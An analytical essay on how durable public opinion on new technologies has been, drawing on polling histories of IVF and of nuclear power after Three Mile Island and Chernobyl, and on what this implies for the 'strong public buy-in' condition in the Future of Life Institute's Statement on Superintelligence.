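# How stable public opinion on new technologies is over decades, and what that means for requiring lasting majorities for superintelligence

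## The demand for lasting public support and how changes in opinion are measured

Polling organisations have surveyed Americans about public policy since the 1930s, and have repeated the same questions about some technologies for decades. Opinion on a technology can change in several ways. Acceptance of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) rose gradually over years, with no single event behind it. Support for nuclear power fell abruptly, by many percentage points within weeks or months of a reactor accident. Opposition to genetically modified food formed early and mostly stayed, while the consensus in favour of vaccines held for a long time before weakening. Overall opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, which demographers call cohort replacement.

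Some campaigners want to prohibit anyone from building superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until the public strongly supports it. They have not said how long that support would have to last. The histories of past technologies are the nearest thing to evidence on how long such support might last.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

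The best-known version of the condition comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* was circulating by 22 October 2025, when plex (2025) copied it to a discussion forum under the same title. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, gives the full one-sentence text. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until two conditions are met: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

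Neither that sentence nor its preamble contains a percentage or a number of years. The text also doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree (the institute's accompanying poll covered only the United States) or what question pollsters should ask.

The drafters left such things out on purpose. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, defended the Statement in November 2025 against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in a debate that Shapira hosted and transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Many people had asked Tegmark why nobody could turn the text directly into a law. He replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because the signatories wanted to establish that most people oppose an uncontrolled race, and experts could then work out the details. He was describing the whole text and gave no figure for public support. *New Statement Calls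 For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, collects other reactions. There, Tegmark compared the Statement to calls to ban child labour, which he said people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, wrote that the Statement was of course not a detailed policy proposal.

That is a fair defence of a public appeal, but it postpones the difficulty. Later documents repeat the condition unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) contains the same two requirements, again with "strong public buy-in" and no number. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence permanently, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*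 (2026). A permanent ban has no lifting condition, so nobody needs to decide when the public has agreed for long enough unless a later Congress considers repealing it.

Duration matters because a poll measures opinion over a few days, while a decision based on it may bind for decades. Tegmark thinks it may bind permanently. He told Ball that if someone releases a superintelligence that takes over, it will be too late to regulate it. Ball put the probability of such a takeover at around 0.01 percent and expected rules to develop gradually from experience, as they did for earlier general-purpose technologies. A public that approves superintelligence too hastily can reconsider if Ball is right, but if Tegmark is right, a temporary majority decides for all later ones. Keeping a prohibition through a brief swing against it does less permanent damage, because legislators can lift it a few years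 later, although Ball would consider the benefits missed in the meantime a serious loss.

One remedy would be a sustained-majority rule, under which support counts as sufficient only if it holds in several polls over a set number of years. Some doubt that any technology could pass such a test. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the Statement's two criteria. Part of that question is historical, and answering it requires care about what a series of polls can measure.

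### Net change and individual change

Most long-running survey series on technologies are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new random sample the same question each time. In a panel survey, they return to the same people. This difference can matter a lot, but it is easy to overlook in a chart.

Repeated cross-sectional surveys, which question a new sample each time, show only the net change in opinion. If 50 percent of one sample supports a technology and 50 percent of a new sample supports it five years later, it may be that nobody changed sides, or that a fifth of the population moved from support to opposition while another fifth moved the other way. A panel survey would distinguish the two cases because it questions the same people each time.

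The second case is plausible. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions in successive surveys, their answers were scarcely more consistent than chance. He concluded that most of them were offering "non-attitudes", answers with no settled view behind them. *Public Opinion, Attitude Stability, and Education Policy*, a study of American views on schools, cites his finding alongside the equally well-established one that the overall split of opinion on major issues stays remarkably steady.

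Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, addressed the suspicion that steady totals are only the average of many people answering at random. They replied that random answers would split evenly, such as 50–50 on a question with two answers. Real splits vary widely from one question to another, many are lopsided, and together they form patterns that a single well-informed person could hold as a coherent set of beliefs. The argument is persuasive as far as totals go, but a steady 60 percent could still contain rather few people who have held the view throughout. Someone who takes "buy-in" to mean a commitment by individuals might not count such a majority as buy-in.

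Over long periods, panels lose members, and a panel recruited today includes nobody who will reach adulthood twenty years from now. Repeated cross-sectional surveys are therefore usually the only evidence of change over decades, and they mix the effects of people revising their views with those of population turnover.

### How large a difference counts as a change

Two samples from a public whose opinion has not changed will almost never give the same percentage. To tell whether opinion has changed between two polls, one has to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

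For one random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 1,000 this comes to about 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96, the conventional factor for 95 percent confidence, gives the familiar margin of plus or minus 3.1 points. A comparison between two polls contains two such errors, one from each sample, and their variances add up:

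1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044

Two polls of 1,000 people with results near 50 percent must differ by about 4.4 points before the change can be distinguished from chance. If support for a technology falls from 52 percent one year to 48 percent the next, the polls show a reversal, meaning that the majority on a question asked in the same words has moved from one side to the other. But a drop of 4 points could be due to chance. Larger samples reduce the error only slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the threshold to 2.2 points takes 4,000 people in each poll.

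Even 4.4 points is too low a threshold for most real surveys. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and this increases the sampling error. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, so the margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. Langer Research, an American polling firm, warns that many published margins leave out the design effect. In its example, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 from a simple random sample, and the margin for one poll grows from 3.1 to 3.8 points. The same correction raises the threshold for a change between two such polls from 4.4 to about 5.4 points. The calculation also assumes a random sample and leaves out errors caused by question wording or by missing people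 the pollster had no way to reach.

In a long series of polls, sampling error can create false changes and hide real ones. At 95 percent confidence, one comparison in twenty will appear significant even when opinion has not changed, so twenty annual polls, with their nineteen year-to-year comparisons, should produce about one false change. A drift of one point a year would rarely be significant between consecutive polls, so someone who compares each poll only with the previous one could miss a twenty-point shift over two decades.

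### What the question asks

The wording of a question can change poll results by far more than sampling error, as surveys on nuclear power have shown. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979, leading pollsters ran more than forty publicly available surveys in under a year. Robert Mitchell reviewed them in 1980 for Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Twelve of the questions linked building more plants with some statement about safety, and Mitchell found that varying the assurance of safety could shift opposition to new plants by 40 percentage points. Between 67 and 75 percent of respondents approved of a temporary moratorium until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent disapproved of the government issuing more licences while insisting on better safety standards.

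A person who wants safety first and reactors second can consistently favour the moratorium and accept the licences, so the two answers don't show that respondents were confused. Reporting either figure alone as "opposition to nuclear power" is misleading.

Polls on superintelligence can lead to the same error, since they have so far tended to resemble the moratorium question. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports on its own website that 69 percent of Americans agreed with a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That answer reveals little about what the same people would think once scientists had reached that consensus. A poll taken then could mention the consensus or leave it out, and if AI is like nuclear power in this respect, that choice might determine whether the public appears to support building superintelligence.

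Ball raised a related worry in his debate with Tegmark. He expected that the Supreme Court, if asked whether a future model was likely to take over the world, would vote nine to none that it was not. But he thought a group of union representatives and other stakeholders might well block the same model if asked whether it could eliminate jobs or be dangerous. His example concerned small bodies, but a pollster's choice of question can influence the public's answer in much the same way.

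Poll results depend on what a question asks about as well as how it is phrased. In October 1978 the Harris poll found that Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in the United States by about two to one, but opposed having one in their own community by 56 percent to 35. After the Three Mile Island accident, no more than 15 to 20 percent in any poll wanted to shut every plant permanently and build no more. A public can thus tolerate the existing use of a technology, support its expansion and refuse a site nearby, all within a year or so. Anyone who treats answers to these different questions as a single trend will find reversals of opinion that never happened.

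Pollsters also decide whether to let people say they are undecided. When they offered that option in questions about nuclear power, about one in three people chose it. Suppose that 40 percent of the public supports a technology, 27 percent opposes it and 33 percent is undecided. Supporters are then about 60 percent of those with an opinion but only 40 percent of the public. The Statement's wording allows either way of counting support.

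### How often opinion on policy changes

The largest study of how often public opinion changes in the United States is still Page and Shapiro's. They collected surveys from 1935 onwards and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words. On 58 percent of these questions, opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points, the smallest change they treated as more than sampling error.

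Some of the remaining questions changed more than once, giving 556 significant changes in total. Of these, 44 percent were smaller than 10 points. Changes as big as 20 or 30 points made up 13 percent, and most of those took many years. Swings back and forth were also uncommon. Of 173 questions with enough readings to detect them, 31 (18 percent) showed what Page and Shapiro called fluctuation: at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three changes within four. Page and Shapiro's book *The Rational Public* (1992) also gives the figures of 1,128 questions and 58 percent, and has a chapter on the subject titled "The Myth of Capricious Change".

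Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected that their 6-point rule ignored the size and distribution of each survey. Six points is about right for samples near 1,000 with an even split, after allowing for the design effect. With 2,000 or more respondents, differences of 4 or 5 points are typically significant, and where opinion divides 90 to 10, as little as 2 points can be enough. When Barabas applied the exact test to part of the data, many cases that had looked stable were reclassified as change. The added changes are all small, however, because they fell below the 6-point threshold.

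A more serious limitation for a rule about majorities is that Page and Shapiro counted percentage points, and a majority depends on where those points fall. A 5-point drop changes little at 80 percent but reverses the result at 52 percent, and they would have counted it as no change in either case. Their intervals also range from weeks to years, so the 58 percent figure does not estimate how many opinions last for decades. Finally, their questions cover all kinds of policy, from wars to Social Security. Opinion on new technologies, about which many people start with no firm view, could well behave differently.

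Public opinion changes little over short intervals. In a separate study of 80 policy questions that pollsters repeated after a few weeks or months, Page and Shapiro found that the first result alone accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the second. Four polls in one year come close to measuring the same thing four times, so they are weak evidence of lasting support. A sustained-majority rule would need polls spread much further apart.

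Page and Shapiro traced nearly all of the 556 changes in opinion to gradual changes in society (including cohort replacement), major events, or new information, much of it from television news. Statements in the media by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts were associated with very large changes. If that still holds, the Statement's two conditions are not independent, because news of a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe would tend to produce some of the public support that is meant to serve as a second check. Page and Shapiro asked who funds such experts and who decides which of them deserve a hearing. In the reactions that thezvi gathered, Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because people would otherwise be angry and not let the company build it.

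## Acceptance that grows with familiarity, as with IVF

People who expect the public to come round to a new technology often cite in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The polls on IVF support a weaker claim than the one Bailey makes in *From yuck to yippee*, a column about the technique's co-inventor Robert Edwards. Bailey describes "initial fear and loathing followed by a warm embrace" and thinks that much technological progress follows the same course. If he is right, early opposition is a poor guide to what the public will eventually want, and a majority for superintelligence may only be a matter of time.

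### When the majority formed

Bailey's account of the fear draws on a 1969 Harris poll, taken when IVF was still hypothetical, in which a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, quotes a fuller description, in which more than half of adults believed that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity.

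Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and Gallup began interviewing Americans about her ten days later. The full results are in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). About 93 percent had heard of the birth. Sixty percent favoured the procedure, 27 percent opposed it and 13 percent had no opinion. Fifty-three percent said they would undergo it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, and 36 percent said they would not.

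A majority accepted IVF within two weeks of the first IVF birth, when hardly anyone could have known a family that had used it. Familiarity therefore cannot have created that majority, though it may have enlarged it later.

It is harder to tell whether most Americans had opposed IVF before the birth. Weber treats the 1978 figure as a repeat of the 1969 poll, but a different company ran the 1978 poll and asked different questions, so the two results do not establish a reversal. People who thought IVF was against God's will probably tended to oppose it too, though someone could believe that and still want infertile couples to have it. When CNN and Time asked about human cloning in 1997, 74 percent called it against God's will and 89 percent called it morally unacceptable, according to figures collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that opposes reproductive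 cloning.

The disapproval in 1969 may have been genuine but not firm. Bernard Barber, who had examined Edwards's work for the Ford Foundation in 1973, told the federal panel that only small circles of experts had been concerned about IVF before the news of Brown's birth. Most of Harris's respondents had presumably given the subject little thought, and their answers may have been close to Converse's "non-attitudes".

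The Center for Genetics and Society rejects the idea that public opinion turned around, calling it an attempt to rewrite history, and says the public's first reaction was fascination and approval. It relies on the same Gallup poll as Bailey. The Center is right about August 1978, but that poll cannot show what people would have said in June.

Gallup's wording also favored IVF, because it mentioned the benefit and the successful outcome but no medical risk. Interviewers explained the procedure and said the embryo was "born like other babies". They then offered two views, that the operation was "not natural" or that "it would allow a husband and wife to have a child" when this was otherwise impossible.

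That same weekend Harris interviewed 1,501 American women for Parents magazine. Of these, 52 percent approved of the procedure, 24 percent disapproved and 24 percent were unsure. Among the women in Gallup's sample, 61 percent were in favour, 29 percent opposed and 10 percent undecided. Support was nine points lower in the Harris poll mostly because more women were unsure. Among women who gave an opinion, about 68 percent were in favour in both polls.

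Harris also found that 63 percent of the women would have prohibited IVF until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects, and only 24 percent wanted it available at once. Since 52 percent approved of IVF, at least 15 percent must have both approved of it and wanted to prohibit it for the time being. Their position resembles the one that the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks people to endorse. A requirement for public buy-in would have been hard to apply to these results, because the same poll found a majority for IVF and a larger one for keeping it off the market until it had been tested further.

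Gallup inferred from its results that most Americans would approve of federal funding for IVF research. Harris had asked about such funding directly, and the women it surveyed opposed it by 50 percent to 42.

### How much support grew afterwards

Australia has the best record of what happened next, because its pollsters kept the same wording. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reported 14 national polls from July 1981 to November 2001, each with about 1,000 respondents. Interviewers asked whether people approved of IVF as a "method for helping married couples who can't have children". Approval was 77 percent in 1981, fell by 8 points the following year and reached 86 percent in 2001. Both the fall and the overall rise are larger than sampling error would normally produce in polls of that size.

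Kovacs and colleagues also pooled the polls and found that average approval was 74.8 percent from July 1982 to January 1997 and 85.6 percent in 2000 and 2001. They suggest that the early fall may have followed bad publicity about issues like discarding surplus embryos. Even then, about 69 percent approved, which is well above a simple majority, but in the second year IVF would have failed a rule that required 70 percent in every poll.

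The American polls changed their question each time, so they don't form a comparable series. The Conversation compares the 28 percent who opposed IVF in 1978 (27 percent in Gallup's original tables) with the 12 percent who told the Pew Research Center in 2013 that using it was morally wrong. But a person can oppose a procedure without thinking it immoral, so some of the decline may come from the change in the question.

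In May 2024 Gallup included IVF in its annual survey of moral values for the first time. *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that 82 percent found it morally acceptable and 10 percent morally wrong. A month earlier, Pew had asked whether access to IVF was a good thing, and 70 percent said it was, 8 percent called it a bad thing and 22 percent were unsure (Schaeffer 2024, *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US*). The polls differ by 12 points on support, but both found very little opposition. Support in the United States has almost certainly grown since 1978, as it did in Australia, but the difference between 60 and 82 percent does not measure the increase.

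### Testing the familiarity hypothesis

According to the familiarity hypothesis, people come to accept a technology as they see it produce benefits without most of the harms that critics predicted. As use spreads, more people know someone who has relied on it, and they begin to judge it by results they have seen, such as a neighbour's child born through IVF, instead of by headlines. Eventually the novelty fades, and many people stop seeing it as a moral question.

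Several facts about IVF are consistent with acceptance growing through familiarity. By the early 2000s, IVF accounted for nearly two in every 100 Australian births, and Kovacs and colleagues give this, together with frequent media discussion, as a possible reason approval rose. Earls cites official US figures of about 2 percent of births, or almost 100,000 a year. In Pew's 2013 survey, 46 percent said using IVF was not a moral issue.

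This evidence is circumstantial, however. The Australian polls didn't compare people who knew an IVF family with people who didn't, and much else changed over those twenty years, including the makeup of the population (younger Americans were already more favourable than older ones in 1978).

In the Australian polls, approval of letting couples donate surplus embryos to other couples rose from 45 percent in July 1982 to 65 percent in August 1993. The undecided share fell from 25 to 5 percent, while disapproval was 30 percent in both polls. The net gain in approval came entirely from the fall in undecided respondents, although individuals may have switched between approval and disapproval.

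Opinion on surrogacy also became more definite over those years. In 1982, 32 percent would have allowed a woman to carry another couple's embryo, 44 percent would not and 24 percent were undecided. In the 1993 poll, which distinguished unpaid from paid surrogacy, 53 percent approved of the unpaid kind and 59 percent disapproved of the paid kind. More exposure seems to have helped Australians form opinions, though not all of those opinions were favourable.

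The most common evidence for the hypothesis is that people who know more about a technology tend to like it more. Gallup found this in 1978, when 75 percent of those who could explain IVF favoured it, against 53 percent of the rest, and concluded that understanding was the key to people's attitudes. But education could account for much of the gap, and learning how IVF works might not have changed anyone's mind. Among those who had heard of the first IVF birth, 55 percent of people with a college education could explain the procedure fully, compared with 18 percent of those who had only been to grade school. The college group was also more likely to favour IVF, by 74 percent to 30.

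Kahan and several colleagues tested this kind of explanation on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Their article *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) reports that few people claimed to know much about the subject, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) notes that many observers had therefore assumed the public would respond favourably as awareness grew.

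Kahan, Braman and colleagues report the study's design and results in a 2008 working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. They surveyed 1,862 Americans online in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning greater benefits relative to risks.

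The information had no overall effect. The average score was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But it moved people in opposite directions depending on their values, which the researchers had measured with a separate set of questions. Those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom in markets averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

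Kahan and colleagues also found that 81 percent of the people already familiar with nanotechnology saw more benefit than risk in it, compared with 47 percent of the unfamiliar. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. The researchers concluded that some people, particularly those with individualistic values, are inclined both to learn about new technologies and to approve of them.

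Opinions shifted only slightly, by about a sixth of a point on a four-point scale, and the group that received the information was not large. The finding that the information did not reassure people in general is more secure than the finding of these shifts. But the experiment tested only the first step of the familiarity hypothesis, since reading two paragraphs is very different from living for twenty years alongside children conceived through IVF. Kahan and colleagues also did not claim that nanotechnology was bound to divide the public.

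While superintelligence is prohibited, the public may have only descriptions and expert opinions to go on when deciding whether to permit it. People would not have used it or known anyone who had. If IVF gained support mainly through use, its history gives little reason to expect support for superintelligence to grow in the same way during a prohibition.

### Why IVF may have been an easy case

A majority appeared quickly in 1978, which suggests that the successful first case mattered a great deal. Kiefer, in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, recalls that doctors had debated whether the procedure could produce a normal baby at all. By the time Gallup asked, newspapers around the world had reported that it had. Most of the women in Harris's sample still wanted further tests, so an unhealthy child could plausibly have produced a very different result. But nobody polled the same people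 before and after the birth, so its effect can only be inferred.

IVF also helped people others could easily picture and sympathise with. In the 1978 Harris survey, 85 percent of women said it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22 percent supported it for infertile single women and 11 percent for lesbians or homosexuals. The procedure was equally new in every case, so novelty cannot explain these differences. Infertility was also common, since 28 percent of the women had tried for a year without conceiving or had heard from a doctor that they would have difficulty.

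In Australia, approval of donor sperm for single women rose from 18 to 38 percent between 1993 and 2000, and for lesbian women from 7 to 31 percent, though majorities still disapproved in 2000. Growing familiarity with fertility treatment may have contributed, but so may changing attitudes towards single mothers and gay people.

Selective memory is also a problem. Bailey's other example is contraception, which American law once treated as a crime and which 90 percent of Americans now find morally acceptable, according to Gallup. Anyone who draws examples from technologies that people now take for granted will find that the public always came to accept them. Human cloning aroused the same religious objection as IVF, but it rarely appears in such lists. Gallup no longer even asks about it specifically, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls*.

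Cloning is an imperfect test of whether familiarity brings acceptance, because the public has had no cloned children to get used to. Genetically modified food is a better counterexample, because opposition persisted after the food reached the shops. Together, the two cases undermine the claim that early revulsion reliably fades, although familiarity may still have helped the public accept IVF.

### Surplus embryos and the Alabama ruling

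IVF commonly produces more embryos than a patient will use, and acceptance of the treatment has not extended to destroying them. In Gallup's May 2024 survey, 82 percent of Americans accepted IVF, but 49 percent said that destroying frozen embryos created by it was morally acceptable and 43 percent said it was wrong. In 1978, within two weeks of the first IVF birth, Harris asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 45 percent said yes and 40 percent said no. The wording and samples differ, so the two polls don't measure a trend, but the public was about as divided after 46 years of IVF as women were in 1978.

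This division became politically important in February 2024, when the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Alabama clinics stopped offering IVF for fear of liability. Within weeks the state passed a law protecting providers from criminal prosecution, and the clinics resumed IVF. Many elected Republicans who supported legal rights for embryos also said they supported IVF.

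Gallup had not asked about IVF in this survey before the ruling, so its figures cannot show whether the ruling changed anyone's mind. The closest question with a longer history is about medical research using stem cells from human embryos. Americans found this research morally acceptable by 63 percent to 29 in 2024, and the Center for Genetics and Society describes that split as stable for several years. This suggests that the ruling drew attention to an existing disagreement without changing it much.

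Many people had apparently not connected IVF with the legal status of embryos. In the same survey, 43 percent favoured giving embryos some of the legal protections that people have, and 51 percent were opposed. Because 82 percent accepted IVF, at least a quarter of the public must have accepted the treatment while favouring these protections, the principle that had just closed Alabama's clinics. A legislator could not predict from the 82 percent majority for IVF how the public would vote on a law that determines whether clinics can operate.

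Most Americans supported legal protection for access to IVF, but there was no majority for or against banning the destruction of embryos created through it. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* reports that about six in ten adults favoured protecting access in June 2024, including 77 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. PBS's *More than 6 in 10 Americans support protecting access* reports that when the same pollsters asked about making it illegal to destroy the embryos, a quarter were in favour, about a third were opposed, and four in ten took neither side.

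## Abrupt breaks after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Unlike IVF, which gained support after a widely publicized success, nuclear power suddenly lost support in polls after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, both of which made headlines around the world. But support for nuclear power had begun to slip before either accident, and some of the lost support returned within months. People who study the polls disagree about how much of the loss was permanent.

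### Support before the accidents

During the 1970s more Americans supported building nuclear plants than opposed it, though the size of the lead varied by pollster. Some years before Three Mile Island, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll. CBS News's first poll on the subject, in 1977, found 69 percent in favour, according to *Nuclear power and the public* (Ramana, 2011). A 1976 poll by the research firm Cambridge Reports, cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, found 48 percent in favour and 31 percent against. Supporters in that poll had a clear lead but not quite a majority, because about a fifth of respondents took neither side.

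That lead was already shrinking before the Three Mile Island accident. Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in American reactor development, had called public acceptance "the most serious question now facing nuclear energy", as Mitchell recalled in Resources. The Harris ratio had fallen to two to one by October 1978, and opposition grew in both the Harris and Cambridge series in the months before the accident.

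Opinion on having a nuclear plant nearby turned sooner. In June 1976, 45 percent of Americans told Gallup they would be against a plant in their area and 42 percent said they would not. In Gallup's next figure, from April 1979, 60 percent were against. Gallup was interviewing less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, but most of the 15-point rise had probably happened before the accident. Harris had found 56 percent against a local plant six months earlier, and the result had hardly changed when CBS News and the New York Times repeated Harris's question shortly after the accident. When the polls before and after an accident are years apart, a gradual shift can easily look like an abrupt break.

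### How much support returned after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979 killed nobody, but it led to an evacuation and frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. The pollster Harris asked Americans, both before the accident and in the months after it, whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. The table gives the margin, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

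| Harris poll | Margin in favour (points) | Part of the 25-point loss still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 | – |
| Just after | 1 | 25 points (100%) |
| August 1979 | 19 | 7 points (28%) |
| October–November 1979 | below zero in two polls | more than 25 points |
| January 1980 | 12 | 14 points (56%) |

Nine months after the accident, supporters again outnumbered opponents, but their lead was still down 14 of the 25 points it had lost. Opposition was 7 points higher than before the accident, so support must have been about 7 points lower.

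The result depends heavily on the end date chosen. In August the public seemed to have largely got over the accident. By the autumn, two polls showed more people against new plants than for them. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, published its report at about the same time. A rule requiring more supporters than opponents would have been satisfied in August, broken in the autumn and satisfied again in January.

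Some of this movement could be chance, since a margin is noisier than a single percentage. For a sample of *n* people, with a share *a* in favour and a share *b* against, the standard error of the margin is √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*). If each Harris poll had 1,000 respondents and a tenth of them were undecided, two margins would have to differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance, or about 10 points with a design effect of 1.5. The initial 25-point fall and the autumn reversal are both far larger than that. The 14-point shortfall in January is also probably real. The 7-point difference between August and January is too small to distinguish from chance on its own.

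Opinion on whether nuclear plants were safe barely changed after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64 percent told Harris that the plants were very or somewhat safe. A week after the accident, 67 percent did, although fewer chose "very safe". But people seem to have wanted more caution. The share who told Gallup that plants should cut back operations until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent in April 1979, then fell to 55 percent in 1980. Many supporters of new plants may have withdrawn their support only until regulators acted, which would help explain why so much of it returned quickly.

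Mitchell offered two reasons why the longer-term reaction was fairly mild: some opinion had already turned before the accident, and people could draw opposite lessons from it. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents could reply that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

Reactions abroad varied just as much. *Resources* compared national polls from before and after the accident and found that opposition rose sharply in Canada and Sweden but changed very little in Japan or West Germany. In France opposition if anything fell, continuing a decline that had begun in 1977. Yet 97 percent of the French had heard of the accident, 76 percent thought it serious or catastrophic, and only 13 percent believed that France was immune from something similar. Evidently, people could recognise that an accident was grave and could happen at home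 without turning against nuclear power.

### Chernobyl and the countries under the fallout

Chernobyl was a much larger accident, and its fallout reached most of the Northern Hemisphere. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, gathered polls from eleven countries on whether people favoured or opposed further development of nuclear power at home. Before the accident, opposition ranged from 28 percent in Greece to 65 percent in the United Kingdom. Afterwards it rose in every country, but by very different amounts. Hohenemser and Renn compared these rises with the average radiation dose people in each country could expect from the fallout over fifty years.

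| Country | Rise in opposition just after Chernobyl (points) | Average expected dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | about 30 | 3.5 |
| Finland | about 30 | 0.83 |
| Greece | about 30 | 0.48 |
| France | 12 | 0.22 |
| United States | 6 | 0.004 |

A year later, opposition had fallen substantially from its peak but was still above its earlier level in every country. Across the countries combined, almost half of the increase remained. In Yugoslavia, opposition rose from 42 to 78 percent within three months and was still 24 points above its starting level after a year.

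The correlation between radiation dose and the rise in opposition was 0.82 immediately after the accident and 0.79 a year later (1 would be a perfect match). Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public response was surprisingly rational. They suggested that people had formed a fairly accurate picture of the danger from news reports and rival experts, allowing for the experts' biases.

This is evidence against the view that the public simply panicked, but a handful of national averages cannot show why opinion changed. Governments in more contaminated countries also tended to do more to protect their citizens, for example by restricting the sale of milk and vegetables, and these measures could have caused alarm. Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition had risen more where protective measures averted more radiation, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether the measures had increased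 opposition, opposition had prompted the measures, or the fallout had caused both.

They also proposed an explanation for why some of the opposition lasted, based on Renn's earlier research on Three Mile Island. In that research, undecided people who turned against nuclear power after the accident tended to stay against it. Some former supporters wavered, then returned to their old view once they felt that the accident had not affected them personally. Opposition should therefore last longest where many people were undecided beforehand, as in Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30 percent had answered "don't know". It should fade most where few were undecided, as in Finland and the United States, where the figure was generally below 5 percent.

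Hohenemser and Renn thought the data fitted their account. But their account also predicts the largest initial rises where many people were undecided, and Finland had one of the largest although very few people there were undecided. The "don't know" figures are also a doubtful measure of how settled opinion was. In 1979, far more Americans called themselves undecided when pollsters offered that option, so a figure below 5 percent may only mean that pollsters did not offer it. The national polls also sampled different people each time, so they could not show who had wavered and who had returned to their earlier view.

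### The same people before and after

A few researchers had happened to survey people shortly before Chernobyl and could survey them again afterward. The most informative of these studies is Verplanken's *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), which followed a sample of Dutch citizens through interviews two months before the accident and one, six, and 19 months after it.

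One month after Chernobyl, the panel was more hostile to nuclear energy than before. The hostility had eased by six months, but at the end of 1987, 19 months after the accident, it was greater than in any earlier interview. If the study had stopped at six months, its results would have looked like another partial recovery.

After Chernobyl, panel members thought a catastrophe at a Dutch plant was far more likely, and their estimates kept rising until the end of 1987. Their belief in the benefits of nuclear energy did not change at first but weakened over time, so growing fear may explain only part of the late rise in hostility. The study also cannot separate the effects of Chernobyl from those of other events in 1987, because it had no comparable group of Dutch people who had not heard of the accident.

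Verplanken also found that the changes people reported in their own views were only weakly related to the changes in their answers between successive interviews. This is a reason to distrust polls that ask people directly whether an event has changed their minds. Soon after Three Mile Island, 42 percent told Cambridge Reports that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said that it had not affected their opinion. Neither figure is good evidence of how many people had changed sides.

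Other panels found smaller effects. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a British survey that Eiser and two colleagues sent just before Chernobyl to people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant. When the researchers contacted the same people again after the accident, opposition to that plant and to new ones had risen only modestly, and people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones.

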